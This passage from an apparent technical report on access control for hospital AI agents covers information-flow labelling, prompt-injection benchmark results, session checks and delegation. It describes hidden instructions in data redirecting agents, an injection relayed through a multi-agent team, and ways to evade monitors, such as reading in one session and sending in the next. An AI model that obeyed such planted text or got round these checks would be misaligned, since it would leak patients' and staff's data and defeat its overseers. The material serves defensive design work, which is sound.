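Only the last column is right in every row, but it is also the hardest to implement in software, because someone has to write down the norms and the staff may not agree on them. Leaving the judgement to the model is risky too. Chen and colleagues report that, in tests based on contextual integrity, assistants disclosed information they should have kept back and also withheld information they could legitimately have shared.

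A hospital would probably combine all of these. It could use the legal categories as a default, add flags for staff who are patients and for open investigations, and check whether the nurse belongs to the care team. Few organisations could rate millions of documents by hand. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a design for company security, would have AI rate them in advance, because there is too little time to do it when a request arrives. But a rating made overnight would miss a colleague admitted this morning, so the enforcement point should look up such facts at the time of the request.

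### Following the data after the agent reads it

Suppose the personnel manager asks the agent why Ward 7 is short of staff, and wants the answer copied to the ward manager. The agent can open both the rota and an occupational-health letter about one nurse's back operation, because the personnel manager is allowed to see them. It then writes a summary and sends it to both managers. The ward manager is allowed to see the rota but not the letter, and nobody has rated the sensitivity of the new summary.

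Many companies search outgoing text for sensitive patterns, such as medical terms or account numbers. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, argues that such filters cannot detect whether an answer derives from material its recipient may not see. For example, a filter would not catch "Off until March, recovering well." The paper also shows that an outsider's email can cause the model to include confidential material in the reply, even when a person reviews both messages. It argues that the model must use only material that everyone involved in the exchange is allowed to see.

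To apply that principle, software has to remember where each piece of text came from. In information-flow control, it attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label on to whatever the agent makes from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system called FIDES that does this. In the Ward 7 example, it could work as follows:

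1. The software around each tool labels what the tool returns. One part of the label lists who may read the data, and the other marks it as untrusted if an outsider could have tampered with it.
2. If a result has a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. To get a summary, the model passes the variables to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. FIDES puts the answer in a new variable.
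4. The new variable inherits the labels of everything that went into it. Its permitted readers are those who may read every source: {personnel manager, ward manager} ∩ {personnel manager, occupational-health doctor} = {personnel manager}.
5. Before the mail goes out, FIDES compares the recipients with the permitted readers. The ward manager is not among them, so it blocks the message.

For an act with serious consequences, such as a payment, FIDES can also require that no untrusted text influenced the decision. The main model can inspect a variable's contents, but the whole conversation then takes on that variable's label, and the checks on later acts become stricter. It is safer to check a channel's members before the agent fetches anything, as Kolhe does, but the software then needs a full list of readers before the work starts.

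In CaMeL, another 2025 design, the main model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and uses them to write a Python program for the whole job, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. An interpreter runs the program and gives any untrusted text to a quarantined model. The interpreter also tracks which sources each value depends on and checks the policy before every tool call. A hidden instruction in the occupational-health letter cannot add a step, because the program was complete before anything opened the letter. For the same reason, CaMeL struggles with a request such as "do whatever this letter asks".

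### How much protection, and how much lost work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the same simulated tasks used to test Progent. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
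| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Workplace chat | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

After Costa and colleagues removed misjudged cases, they found that 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks, and none succeeded against either agent with checks. Hiding data in variables let the agent do much of the work that the checks would otherwise have blocked, except in travel, where GPT-4o handled the variables badly. Using o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%.

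Newer models narrow the gap further. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), FIDES with GPT-5 completed 57.1% of the tasks without human approval, and 78.9% when a person could approve actions that failed the check. Its successor, Prudentia, shows the model the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning. Prudentia completed 72.7% without approval and 80.0% with it, and the number of approvals needed across completed tasks fell from about 41 to about 7.

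CaMeL's results are less favourable. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran it on the banking tasks with two recent models. Turning on the policy checks cut the share of tasks completed by almost half, from 66.7% to 37.5% with one model and from 70.8% to 37.5% with the other. No attack succeeded in the completed runs with checks, but only five in 622 had succeeded without them, so the fixed plan provided nearly all the protection in that suite. With its checks on, Garby and colleagues' own agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks, because its plan can declare that it trusts a particular file. Attacks on this agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both through such a declaration.

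All these tests cover less than the hospital needs. Their attackers plant instructions in data, and no test includes a curious nurse with a valid login. Costa and colleagues also marked as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, so the trust labels were correct by design. The zeros show that enforcement works when the labels are right, but not how often a hospital would get them right, which is probably the harder problem.

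### People who neither asked nor were looked up

A patient's chart may record that the patient's brother has schizophrenia. The brother has never used the agent, the hospital has no chart for him, and he may not know that anyone wrote this down. The initiator check and the target check would both miss him.

Chen and colleagues reviewed 118 risks and classified the people involved other than the main user. In 23 of 123 classifications, the person had never used the assistant directly. In eight of these, the person appeared in someone else's messages or files, and in the other 15, the person was near a microphone or camera or exposed to what the assistant did. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, so they don't show how often such harm occurs. Researchers had built or tested a response to only 27.1% of the 118 risks. They only proposed one for another 59.3% and offered none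 for the rest.

To protect the brother, the hospital can label the family history separately from the rest of the chart and leave it out of summaries that don't need it. Labels don't help people whom an action can harm without disclosing anything private about them. If the agent grants one nurse's leave by moving another nurse's shift, for example, the second nurse loses a weekend. Chen and colleagues describe scheduling agents that committed to a plan before establishing whether everyone affected was available. For actions like these, the enforcement point needs a list of the people who could lose out and a rule about whose agreement the agent must get first.

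### Labels that are wrong, missing or lost

If someone saves the occupational-health letter in a folder open to the whole ward, software that takes its labels from the folder will list the whole ward as permitted readers. FIDES would then let the agent mail the letter to all of them. Kolhe concedes that checking a channel's members has the same weakness, since inaccurate permissions lead to wrong answers. An unlabelled document should get the strictest label until somebody rates it, which is safe but creates work.

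Labels can also disappear when data moves between programs. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague named Julie a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the instruction as untrusted, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. Sending instructions and data through separate channels, with the labels attached, prevented this. In a larger test with five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with separate channels. These runs used no policies about who may read what, so they tested only whether an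 attacker could redirect the agents.

Labels are hard to apply in some older hospital systems because these can be operated only through their screens. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the same click might log in or delete a record, depending on what is on the screen. For such a system, the hospital would do better to limit which records the agent's login can display.

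A secrecy label also should not be relaxed just because an answer is short, since even a yes or no can be sensitive, as in the answer to "Is this nurse HIV-positive?" Zhou and Zhang make a similar point about asking whether a draft is approved for release, where a single "yes" can send confidential data out of the organisation. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, because so short an answer can hardly carry a hidden instruction. They mention that the same method could relax secrecy, though they did not use it for this in their tests. Kolluri and colleagues gave Prudentia no way to lower a secrecy label, because whether that is appropriate depends on the situation, so a person has to approve the particular act instead.

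### Harmless facts that add up

The rota shows that a nurse is away every second Tuesday, and the car-park log shows the nurse's car outside the cancer clinic on the same days. Everyone on the ward is allowed to see both records, which together suggest a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues describe the same risk in personal assistants that combine messages, calendars and documents to infer sensitive information about people the user knows.

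Label tracking doesn't catch this, because anyone allowed to read all the sources can also read the result. If everyone on the ward may read the rota and the log, they may also read the conclusion drawn from them. That rule works only if a combination is never more sensitive than its most sensitive part, but here the conclusion is more sensitive than either the rota or the log.

There are too many dangerous combinations of facts for the hospital to write a rule for each one. With 20 kinds of fact about each employee, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three. A more practical rule would limit how many kinds of fact about one person the agent may gather for one task, and send anything beyond that to a reviewer. A slow search spread over several weeks would still avoid this limit. The EU's Court of Justice recognised the problem in 2022, when it held that publishing the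 name of a person's spouse or partner can reveal the person's sexual orientation, and that such data therefore belong to the GDPR's special categories.

### When a refusal gives the secret away

Suppose the agent will tell any nurse which ward a colleague works on, except for 30 of the hospital's 3,000 employees, whose entries the hospital has restricted because of, say, a stalker or an investigation. A fault also hides three ordinary entries. Before asking, a nurse would put the chance that a given colleague is restricted at 30 in 3,000, or 1%. After a refusal, the chance is 30 in 33, or about 91%.

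Softer wording wouldn't help, because the nurse learns from the refusal itself. For patient charts, pretending that no record exists would be dangerous, since a doctor might conclude that the patient has no known allergies. It would be better for the agent to refuse every nurse outside the care team, for every patient and in the same words, so that a refusal reveals only that the nurse is not on the team. Emergency staff will need a way past this rule. For the ward directory, the hospital could give everyone the switchboard number instead, though that would be less convenient.

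An agent can also reveal a secret by acting on it. If it is instructed to ask the ward manager to ring personnel whenever a nurse has an open disciplinary case, the manager may guess that there is a case even if the message doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not prevent such leaks. Preventing them would mean forbidding almost any visible act after the agent had read something secret. Garby and colleagues note that a blocked attempt can also reveal a secret if the block depends on that secret. One such leak is small, but software that retries freely can repeat it, so the hospital should limit retries after a block.

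### Labelling too much

Each new source can shrink the set of permitted readers but never enlarge it, so long tasks tend to produce answers that hardly anyone is allowed to see. Suppose each document used in a report is open to 90% of the 3,000 staff, with exclusions made at random. A report that draws on ten documents is open to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the staff. A report that draws on 50 is open to about 0.5%, or 15 people.

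Bhatt and colleagues address an extreme form of this, in which a company trains a model on its own files. By their principle, only someone allowed to read every training document may use the model, and if the company includes all its private files, there might be no such person. Their solution, which Microsoft sells as part of Copilot Tuning, looks for a group of users and a set of documents that everyone in the group is allowed to read, though including more documents generally means fewer users.

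Labeling too much as sensitive can also make the hospital less safe. If the agent constantly asks for approval, people begin to approve without reading, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. Forbidding the agent to send anything once it has read something private would avoid these requests but stop much ordinary work.

The agent can often read less. If the personnel manager only needs to know how many nurses are away from Ward 7, the agent can count them from the rota without opening the occupational-health letter, and it can send the answer to the ward manager.

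## How the four checks combine into one decision

Before the agent can tell the personnel manager how many nurses are away from Ward 7, the enforcement point must make a single decision based on the initiator, the target, the exact action and the subject's sensitivity. The hospital would get some decisions wrong if it kept a separate list of acceptable answers for each check and allowed any act that passed all four, even if the lists were very short.

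### Why separate lists allow too much

Suppose the agent handles changes to the ward rota and the salary file, and every change needs someone to propose it and someone to approve it. Nurses propose rota changes on paper. The hospital wants the agent to accept three instructions: the ward manager may approve rota changes, the ward manager may propose salary changes, and the payroll office may approve salary changes. The lists therefore contain two initiators, two targets and two actions, which combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways.

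| Instruction | Ward rota | Salary file |
|---|---|---|
| Ward manager proposes a change | allowed by mistake | intended |
| Ward manager approves a change | intended | allowed by mistake |
| Payroll office proposes a change | allowed by mistake | allowed by mistake |
| Payroll office approves a change | allowed by mistake | intended |

Some of the five mistakes hardly matter, such as letting the payroll office propose a rota change. But the ward manager can now both propose and approve a pay rise, perhaps their own. Shortening the lists would not fix this, because each of the six entries is needed for at least one intended instruction. Adding a fourth list that accepted both ordinary and sensitive records would only raise the count to 16.

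The rule therefore has to name whole combinations:

R = {(ward manager, rota, approve), (ward manager, salary file, propose), (payroll office, salary file, approve)}

The enforcement point allows an act only if its combination is in R. OAuth's detailed permissions can express this if the hospital writes a separate access description for each intended combination, as Lodderstedt and colleagues do for contacts and photos.

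Tallam points out that an organisation can recreate the problem by leaving each check to a different system. The login service confirms that the ward manager has logged in, the network lets the agent reach the salary system, and a filter finds no secret data in the message. All three results are correct, but no system has checked whether a ward manager may approve a pay rise. Tallam would have one system with all the facts make the decision once, and have the other systems carry it out.

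*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, gives the enforcement point a common format for sending the whole question to a separate decision service in one message. The message names the acting party, the action and the resource, and can add context such as the time of day. The standard has no dedicated field for capacity or the sensitivity of the person concerned, though the hospital could add both as extra properties. Each organisation sets its own policy, so a decision service could receive the whole combination and still check it against four separate lists.

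### From four answers to one decision

The procedure starts from refusal, and an act goes ahead only if it passes every step:

1. The enforcement point collects the facts. It takes the initiator and capacity from the task record, matches the target's name to a real object, reads the operation with all its parameters, and looks up whom or what the act concerns. It does not guess at a missing fact.
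2. It looks for a rule that covers this initiator, in this capacity, doing exactly this to this target. The act must also fall within the agent's ceiling and the task grant.
3. It looks up what the sensitivity of the person or matter demands, such as a recent login, a place on the care team or a second person's approval, and checks that the request meets every demand.
4. It compares the act with what the agent has already done in the same task.

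Sensitivity does not work well as a fourth yes or no, since staff often have good reasons to open sensitive records. It is better to let sensitivity raise the price of an act. Let s be the sensitivity, D(s) the set of demands that go with it, and E the evidence that comes with the request. The enforcement point permits the act, subject to the comparison with earlier acts, only if

(initiator in this capacity, target, exact action) ∈ R and D(s) ⊆ E.

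As s rises, D(s) may gain demands but never lose any. A low sensitivity also cannot rescue an act that no rule covers.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, turns part of this into a score. Each action gets three ratings between 0 and 1, for how irreversible it is (ρ), how far its effects could reach (Bl) and how sensitive the data are (Se). The score is a weighted sum:

I(a) = w₁ρ(a) + w₂Bl(a) + w₃Se(a)

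If the score exceeds a threshold, someone must approve that exact action. Suppose the hospital sets the weights at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the threshold at 0.5. Mailing a letter is irreversible (1.0) and reaches one person (0.1). If the letter is about parking (0.1), the score is 0.40 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.46, and the agent may send it. If it is about drug treatment (0.9), the score is 0.40 + 0.03 + 0.27 = 0.70, and someone must approve it first.

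In a sum, however, low ratings can offset a high one. If someone rates reading as fully reversible, opening a patient's psychiatric notes scores only 0.03 + 0.30 = 0.33, even with sensitivity at its maximum. Muruaga's design also limits each session to listed classes of data, which would catch this case if psychiatric notes had their own class. A hospital that uses such a score should still set some requirements for the most sensitive records that apply whatever the total.

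The decision can have more than two outcomes. Tallam lists six ways to intervene, including narrowing the agent's permissions, passing the decision to someone with more authority, and reversing a completed action. For the hospital, four outcomes cover most cases: permit, narrow, ask and refuse. Gazitt and colleagues' standard allows only a true or false answer, but a refusal can include instructions, such as to log in again by a stronger method. "Ask" can therefore be sent as a refusal that explains how to fix the problem.

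Approval rules should describe the effect that needs approval instead of the command that usually produces it. Tallam's example is a rule that requires approval for sending external email. An agent can unintentionally bypass this rule by reaching the same result through an action the rule does not mention, such as putting a file on a public web page.

### Five requests to the hospital's agent

In the table, a request fails on one check alone if changing that answer, and nothing else, would let it through.

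| Request | Initiator and capacity | Target | Exact action | What sensitivity demands | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse asks for the nurse's own leave balance | pass | pass | pass | nothing more | permit |
| A payroll clerk, writing as a private user, asks for Ward 7's total pay in October | fail: only the payroll office may see it | pass | pass | nothing more | refuse |
| The payroll office asks the agent to email Sam Patel a tax form | pass | fail: two employees have that name | pass | nothing more | ask which one |
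| The on-call pharmacist asks for a patient's whole chart | pass | pass | fail: the role covers only current prescriptions | a shift that is still running: met | narrow to current prescriptions |
| The personnel manager asks for any disciplinary file on an employee who is the manager's brother | pass | pass | pass | a reader with no family tie to the employee: not met | refuse |

The clerk's request fails only on capacity, and the same clerk could get the figure by asking from the payroll office's workspace.

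The personnel manager's request fails only the sensitivity check, since the manager may open disciplinary files on other employees. The refusal does not reveal whether a file exists, because it is based on a family tie that the manager already knows. But the hospital can apply this demand only if it has recorded the tie, and many personnel systems do not list siblings.

Every check has to pass because strength in one does not make up for failure in another. Being certain of the manager's identity, for example, does not make the brother's case any fairer. A system that added up the results might let this request through because it passes three of the four checks.

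When the clerk answers the question about Sam Patel, the enforcement point has to run the whole procedure again. If the clerk chose the employee whose home address the hospital restricts because of a stalker, the sensitivity check will require more than it did before.

### Permitted acts that add up to a leak

Suppose the personnel office may read a confidential investigation report and write to a recruitment agency outside the hospital. An agent that does both in one task can mail the report to the agency. The check on the exact action would prevent this if the grant fixed the text of the message, but the agent composes much of its ordinary mail during the task. Under the OpenID standard, an enforcement point can ask about both acts in one message, but that would not help either, because the decision service treats the questions as independent of each other.

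*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens without an attacker. An agent built on Qwen3-30B, a small open model, was given a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but the user had agreed to only a limited total. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose made no measurable difference (20 of 60). A guard that tracked what the agent had already disclosed reduced the number to zero and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the rate depends heavily on the model.

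The enforcement point therefore has to keep a record of what the agent has done during the task. Tallam suggests rules such as "after reading confidential content, no messages to outsiders", or "after opening customer A's records, do not open customer B's". Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) add another rule in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. Once an agent has read material that outsiders may have written, it should need fresh authorisation before it changes or sends anything, even if the grant already includes the tool. An agent that sorts a hospital's mail all day would then need fresh authorisation for nearly every reply, so the hospital would have to reserve the rule for more important actions.

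### The session check in Bounded Agents

Label tracking catches such leaks by following the data itself. Muruaga's method tracks only the types of action the agent takes, which makes it cruder but simpler to install. A gateway between the agent and its tools assigns each tool a type, such as "read", "write", "send inside" or "send outside". The gateway records, in order, the types the agent has used in the session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination.

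A forbidden pair is two types of act that must not occur in the same session. If "read" and "send outside" are a forbidden pair, the agent can read the investigation report, but the gateway will then block the message to the agency. An agent could get around this by copying the report into a new document and sending the copy to a colleague's mailbox inside the hospital. Muruaga therefore also allows longer forbidden sequences, here "read, write, send inside", which the gateway detects even when other acts occur between them.

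An act must meet six conditions, one of which includes the session check. The others cover the agent's identity, a link to this particular task, approval where the score requires it, a working record of the decision, and a purpose that the person starting the session declared in advance. If the gateway cannot reach its record store, it refuses the act. Refusing is the safe default for a payment, but it would be a problem for a pharmacist who needs a prescription list during a network fault.

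Muruaga proves that the session check works under stated assumptions. Suppose a leak requires both a read and a message to an outsider, and that pair is on the list. When the agent attempts the second act, the gateway finds the first in its record and refuses, so the agent can never complete both. The proof holds only if the list contains at least one necessary pair for every outcome the hospital wants to prevent. The gateway must also decide on one act at a time, since two agents working in parallel could otherwise get both acts approved by submitting the read and the message at the same moment.

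The same simplicity makes the check imprecise. It ignores the order of the two actions in a pair, so an agent that has written to the agency in the morning cannot read the report later in that session, even though nothing could leak that way unless the agent wrote again. It also treats reading the report and reading the canteen menu as the same type of action, "read", unless somebody divides that type into finer ones.

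Some jobs need two actions that the pair check forbids in combination. If the personnel office asks the agent to read the report and send it to the hospital's lawyers, the declared purpose includes both acts, and Muruaga's design lifts the ban on the pair for that session. It lifts the ban before the work starts, so nothing the model writes can affect that decision. The hospital then has to rely on the recipient check to keep the report from going to the wrong outsider.

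### What the tests found

Muruaga's evaluation covers 3,154 instances, some of which share underlying tasks. The most informative part inserts the attacker's call into the agent's sequence of actions after its first legitimate call. This simulates an attack that has already persuaded the model, so the model's resistance cannot improve the result. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded in 609 pairings of a task and an attack from AgentDojo.

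| Attack | No defence | All six conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100, depending on the setting | 0 |
| Destroying data | 38.6 | 4.0 |
| Manipulating records, such as calendar entries | 90.5 | 12.1 |

The session check produced most of the improvement in the first row. It did little against destruction and manipulation, which often take only one act. The improvement there came mainly from comparing each act with the declared purpose. Eighteen attacks still succeeded. Fourteen used the same type of act as the legitimate work, such as writing a false calendar entry during a task that called for writing calendar entries. The other four were able to delete files because nobody had put "read" and "delete" on the list of forbidden pairs.

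Another test shows how much depends on that list. InjecAgent is a set of 1,054 cases in which text returned by a tool is meant to trigger a harmful call. Muruaga ran only the rules on these cases, without a live model. The rules blocked all 544 attempts to steal data when the list was complete, but let 39.9% through when one pair was missing. A hospital that overlooked a single combination could lose much of its protection without noticing, because the gateway would still refuse everything else.

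Writing the list is manageable. For office work, Muruaga sorted 32 tools into eight types and used seven of the 28 possible pairs of types, plus eight longer sequences. But Muruaga wrote the rules for these benchmarks and corrected faulty configurations before the final runs. The zeros therefore show how the gateway performs with a good list, and a hospital's first list will probably be worse.

The design does not check the parameters of a single call, so it cannot distinguish a payment to a legitimate account from a payment to a thief if both are of a permitted type. This gap shows in the rest of InjecAgent, where 60.4% of the 510 attacks that needed only one harmful act still succeeded. The checks on the target and the exact action are meant to stop these attacks.

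Rules on single calls may be enough to stop the AgentDojo attacks. Muruaga also ran an earlier version of Progent, the program that checks each call's arguments, with handwritten rules on the same tasks. No attack succeeded against either system, and the agents completed similar shares of their work. The AgentDojo results therefore give little reason to prefer a session check to good rules on each call. The argument for having both depends on tasks where nobody can write such exact rules in advance.

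The protection also prevented the agent from completing some legitimate tasks. Muruaga measured this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairings, in two settings. In the strict setting, the gateway refused every act that needed approval. In the interactive setting, a simulated person approved any act that lacked only an approval. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

| Tasks | No defence | Strict | Interactive |
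|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2 | 81.5 | 86.7 |
| Banking | 68.8 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Travel | 59.8 | 55.7 | 60.0 |
| Workplace chat | 73.0 | 56.5 | 60.0 |

Overall, task success fell by 13.9 percentage points in the strict setting and 8.6 in the interactive one. Banking lost more than a quarter of its completed tasks under strict rules, which is a lot for a payroll office. The interactive figure is somewhat optimistic because the simulated person was always available and never refused. Computing time was not a problem, since 99% of decisions took at most 0.24 milliseconds on an idle laptop, excluding network delay.

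### Why the decision belongs outside the model

The hospital could instead put all these rules into the model's instructions and ask it to follow them. Models do follow such instructions most of the time. Surapani and colleagues argue that this is good enough for the quality of a text but not for an irreversible act, because an attacker can simply try again. Muruaga cites a public competition in which all 13 leading models obeyed some hidden instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Take the lowest rate, one success in 200 attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 200 emails has a chance of

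1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of getting at least one through. An enforcement point that refuses the act will refuse it on the two-hundredth attempt as well, provided that the facts it uses have not changed.

Moving the decision into ordinary software achieves little if the software relies on the model to identify who asked or how sensitive a record is. Those facts have to come from the login session and the hospital's own records. The model can still help, for example by proposing a narrower request after a refusal.

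A fixed procedure also returns the same decision for the same inputs. Tallam's decision procedure uses only the chain of delegation, the proposed act, the policy and the state of the session, so anyone with a record of all four can rerun a disputed decision. A model asked twice whether a clerk may see Ward 7's pay might give two different answers, each with a plausible reason.

But ordinary software also makes mistakes, and it repeats them consistently. In one of Muruaga's benchmarks, two kinds of export tool got past the gateway because the software had classed them as "write" instead of "send outside". A person reading the tools' names would probably have noticed the error, and a language model might have too. It would make sense to let a model object to actions the rules allow, but not approve actions the rules forbid.

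### What can still go wrong when every check passes

The checks limit which acts the agent can carry out, but they do not assess whether an act is a good idea. If the on-call pharmacist asks for a summary of a patient's prescriptions and the model writes 50 milligrams where the record has 5, the initiator, target, operation and sensitivity all pass the checks. Muruaga explicitly does not address whether a single authorised act is the right one.

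A message can also fit its rule and still contain the wrong material. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email whose recipient and format are correct but whose text includes customer data from another task. A session record will not connect the two tasks if they ran in separate sessions. An attacker can avoid Muruaga's check in the same way, by getting the agent to read a file in one session and send it in the next. This was the only one of 24 attack variants that succeeded in tests designed to break the system. The hospital could keep the history for longer, but the blunt pairs would block more ordinary work.

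Some leaks do not show up in any single session, however good its record. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling agent that is allowed to tell outsiders when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose ten and eleven o'clock are both free. The agent offers ten when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting, and eleven when it is a confidential interview. Each offer is proper on its own, but anyone who works out the pattern can learn about the interview.

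Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot catch any leak of this kind. The rule requires any two runs with the same free times to produce the same offers. A single run cannot break this rule, so flagging one on its own would be a false alarm.

They also tried nine language models as monitors, with 30 trials each. When the models judged the leaking agent's actions one by one, eight never blocked it, and the ninth blocked it in three trials, not much more often than it blocked a harmless agent. When the same models could compare both runs, eight found the leak every time. The hospital could compare runs in an occasional audit, or it could let the scheduling agent see only which times are free, which would make the agent somewhat less useful. In 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pandey and colleagues found no such leak, so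 the problem may be rare in practice.

People with genuine authority can misuse it. A payroll officer who wants to steal a colleague's salary can ask the agent, in the right capacity, to change that colleague's bank account. If the change is sensitive enough to require a second officer's approval, and that officer is in on the theft, the request passes every check and the agent will change the account.

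## Passing authority to other agents, and ending it

The hospital's central agent can delegate work to other agents. Suppose the payroll office asks why overtime on Ward 7 doubled in October, and the central agent passes the question to a second agent that analyses spreadsheets. The central agent's task grant lets it read and correct every ward's October hours, but the second agent only needs to read Ward 7's. If the central agent passes on its own credential, the second agent can change every ward's hours too, and so can anyone who hides an instruction in a spreadsheet it opens.

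Attenuation is the rule that a holder may narrow authority when passing it on, but never widen it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, applies this rule at every handover so that an attacker who takes over one helper does not also take over the whole system. RFC 8693 can record a chain of agents, but it does not require each token to be narrower than the last. Enforcement should not depend on the central agent, which may be careless, or on the helper, which an attacker may already control.

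### Restrictions that a holder cannot remove

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) described a credential that enforces part of the rule with cryptography. Anyone who holds a macaroon may use it, as with the cookies that websites use to recognise a logged-in visitor. A macaroon also carries a list of restrictions, called caveats, and the system that issued it accepts only requests that meet all of them.

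The method relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a text using a secret key. Nobody can feasibly compute the fingerprint without the key, or recover the key from the fingerprint. In a macaroon, each fingerprint becomes the key for the next one:

1. The staff-records system picks a random number n and computes s₀ = HMAC(K, n). The key K never leaves the system.
2. The system adds a restriction and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "October hours only"). It gives the central agent n, the restriction and s₁, but keeps s₀ to itself.
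3. The central agent adds a restriction of its own and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "Ward 7, read only"). It gives the helper n, both restrictions and s₂, but not s₁.
4. When the helper presents the macaroon, the staff-records system starts from K, works through the list and checks that it arrives at s₂. It then compares the request with both restrictions.

To delete "Ward 7, read only" from the list, the helper would have to present s₁, which it cannot compute from s₂. Adding "all wards" would have no effect, because the earlier restriction still applies. But the helper can add "until 17:00" and pass the macaroon to a third agent without contacting the staff-records system.

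A restriction can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that the payroll clerk is still logged in. Birgisson and colleagues point out that such proofs can be valid for only seconds, which makes them useful for ending authority as well as limiting it.

Macaroons have two drawbacks for a hospital. Only the issuing system can check one, because the check needs K. And a thief who copies one can use it within its restrictions, which is a reason to tie it to a particular network address. A larger problem is that the central agent doesn't have to add a restriction before it passes its macaroon on. Models that choose a more powerful tool than the task needs may well pass on more authority than the task needs, too.

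### Why the blast radius cannot grow along a chain

In Muruaga's design, the gateway does the narrowing, so it does not depend on the lender's judgement. Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it must not complete (X). At each handover, the gateway combines the lender's scope with the scope the hospital has set for the borrower's role:

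(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

For the overtime question, this might give:

| Part of the scope | Central agent | Helper's role | Helper's scope for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | hours, pay rates | hours, rota | hours |
| Actions | read, write | read, export | read |
| Data classes | staff, financial | staff | staff |
| Forbidden combinations | read + send outside | read + write | both |

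The helper's role includes the rota, but the central agent cannot pass on access it does not have. Prohibitions accumulate down the chain, so no later agent can remove one. The first three parts are still separate lists, which allow too many combinations. A hospital should therefore also use Muruaga's optional map of the actions permitted on each resource.

The scope comes with a budget of six ceilings, which limit the length of the chain, the total blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, movement between domains and computing cost. To measure blast radius, the hospital gives each resource r a score between 0 and 1, blast(r). Let Rᵢ be the resources in the scope of the i-th agent in the chain, βᵢ its ceiling and cᵢ the amount already used. The agent can reach

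BRᵢ = {r in Rᵢ : blast(r) ≤ βᵢ − cᵢ}.

Muruaga proves that this set never grows along a chain. Because scopes intersect, Rᵢ contains nothing that Rᵢ₋₁ lacks. Ceilings never rise, so βᵢ ≤ βᵢ₋₁. Each agent inherits the amount its lender has used, so cᵢ ≥ cᵢ₋₁. The amount left, βᵢ − cᵢ, is therefore no larger than the lender's, and the borrower can reach only resources that the lender could reach. The same argument applies to every later handover.

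Muruaga's sample scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record, 0.78 for an external email and 0.88 for a production database. By default, each handover cuts the ceiling to 70%. Suppose all five resources are in every agent's scope, and each agent changes one calendar entry before passing the work on.

| Agent | Ceiling | Used before it starts | Left | Within reach |
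|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central agent | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | all five |
| Helper | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.56 | team document, calendar entry |
| Helper's helper | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.21 | calendar entry |

The proof would fail if agents did not inherit past use. Suppose the central agent had used 0.70 of its 1.00 and the helper started from zero. The helper could then change a team document even though the central agent no longer could.

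All 99 of Muruaga's test chains behaved as the design predicts. But the theorem only rules out growth in authority, so if a hospital doesn't lower the ceiling or narrow the scope, the helper is as dangerous as the central agent. The default cut, however, is too restrictive in long chains. After six handovers the ceiling is 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, which is too low for the last agent to change even a calendar entry.

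### Six kinds of delegation

*Overlaying Governance* distinguishes six kinds of delegation, some of which an organisation can combine.

| Kind | What the lender allows | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the lender may do | An agent with all the finance director's permissions |
| Scoped | Some of the lender's actions or resources | Reading Ward 7's October hours |
| Conditional | Use only while a condition holds | Reading mail only from inside the hospital's network |
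| Depth-bounded | A fixed number of further handovers | The helper may not pass the work on |
| Temporal | Use only between stated times | Access until 17:00 |
| Group | Use only if several principals agree | Two payroll officers authorise a payment run |

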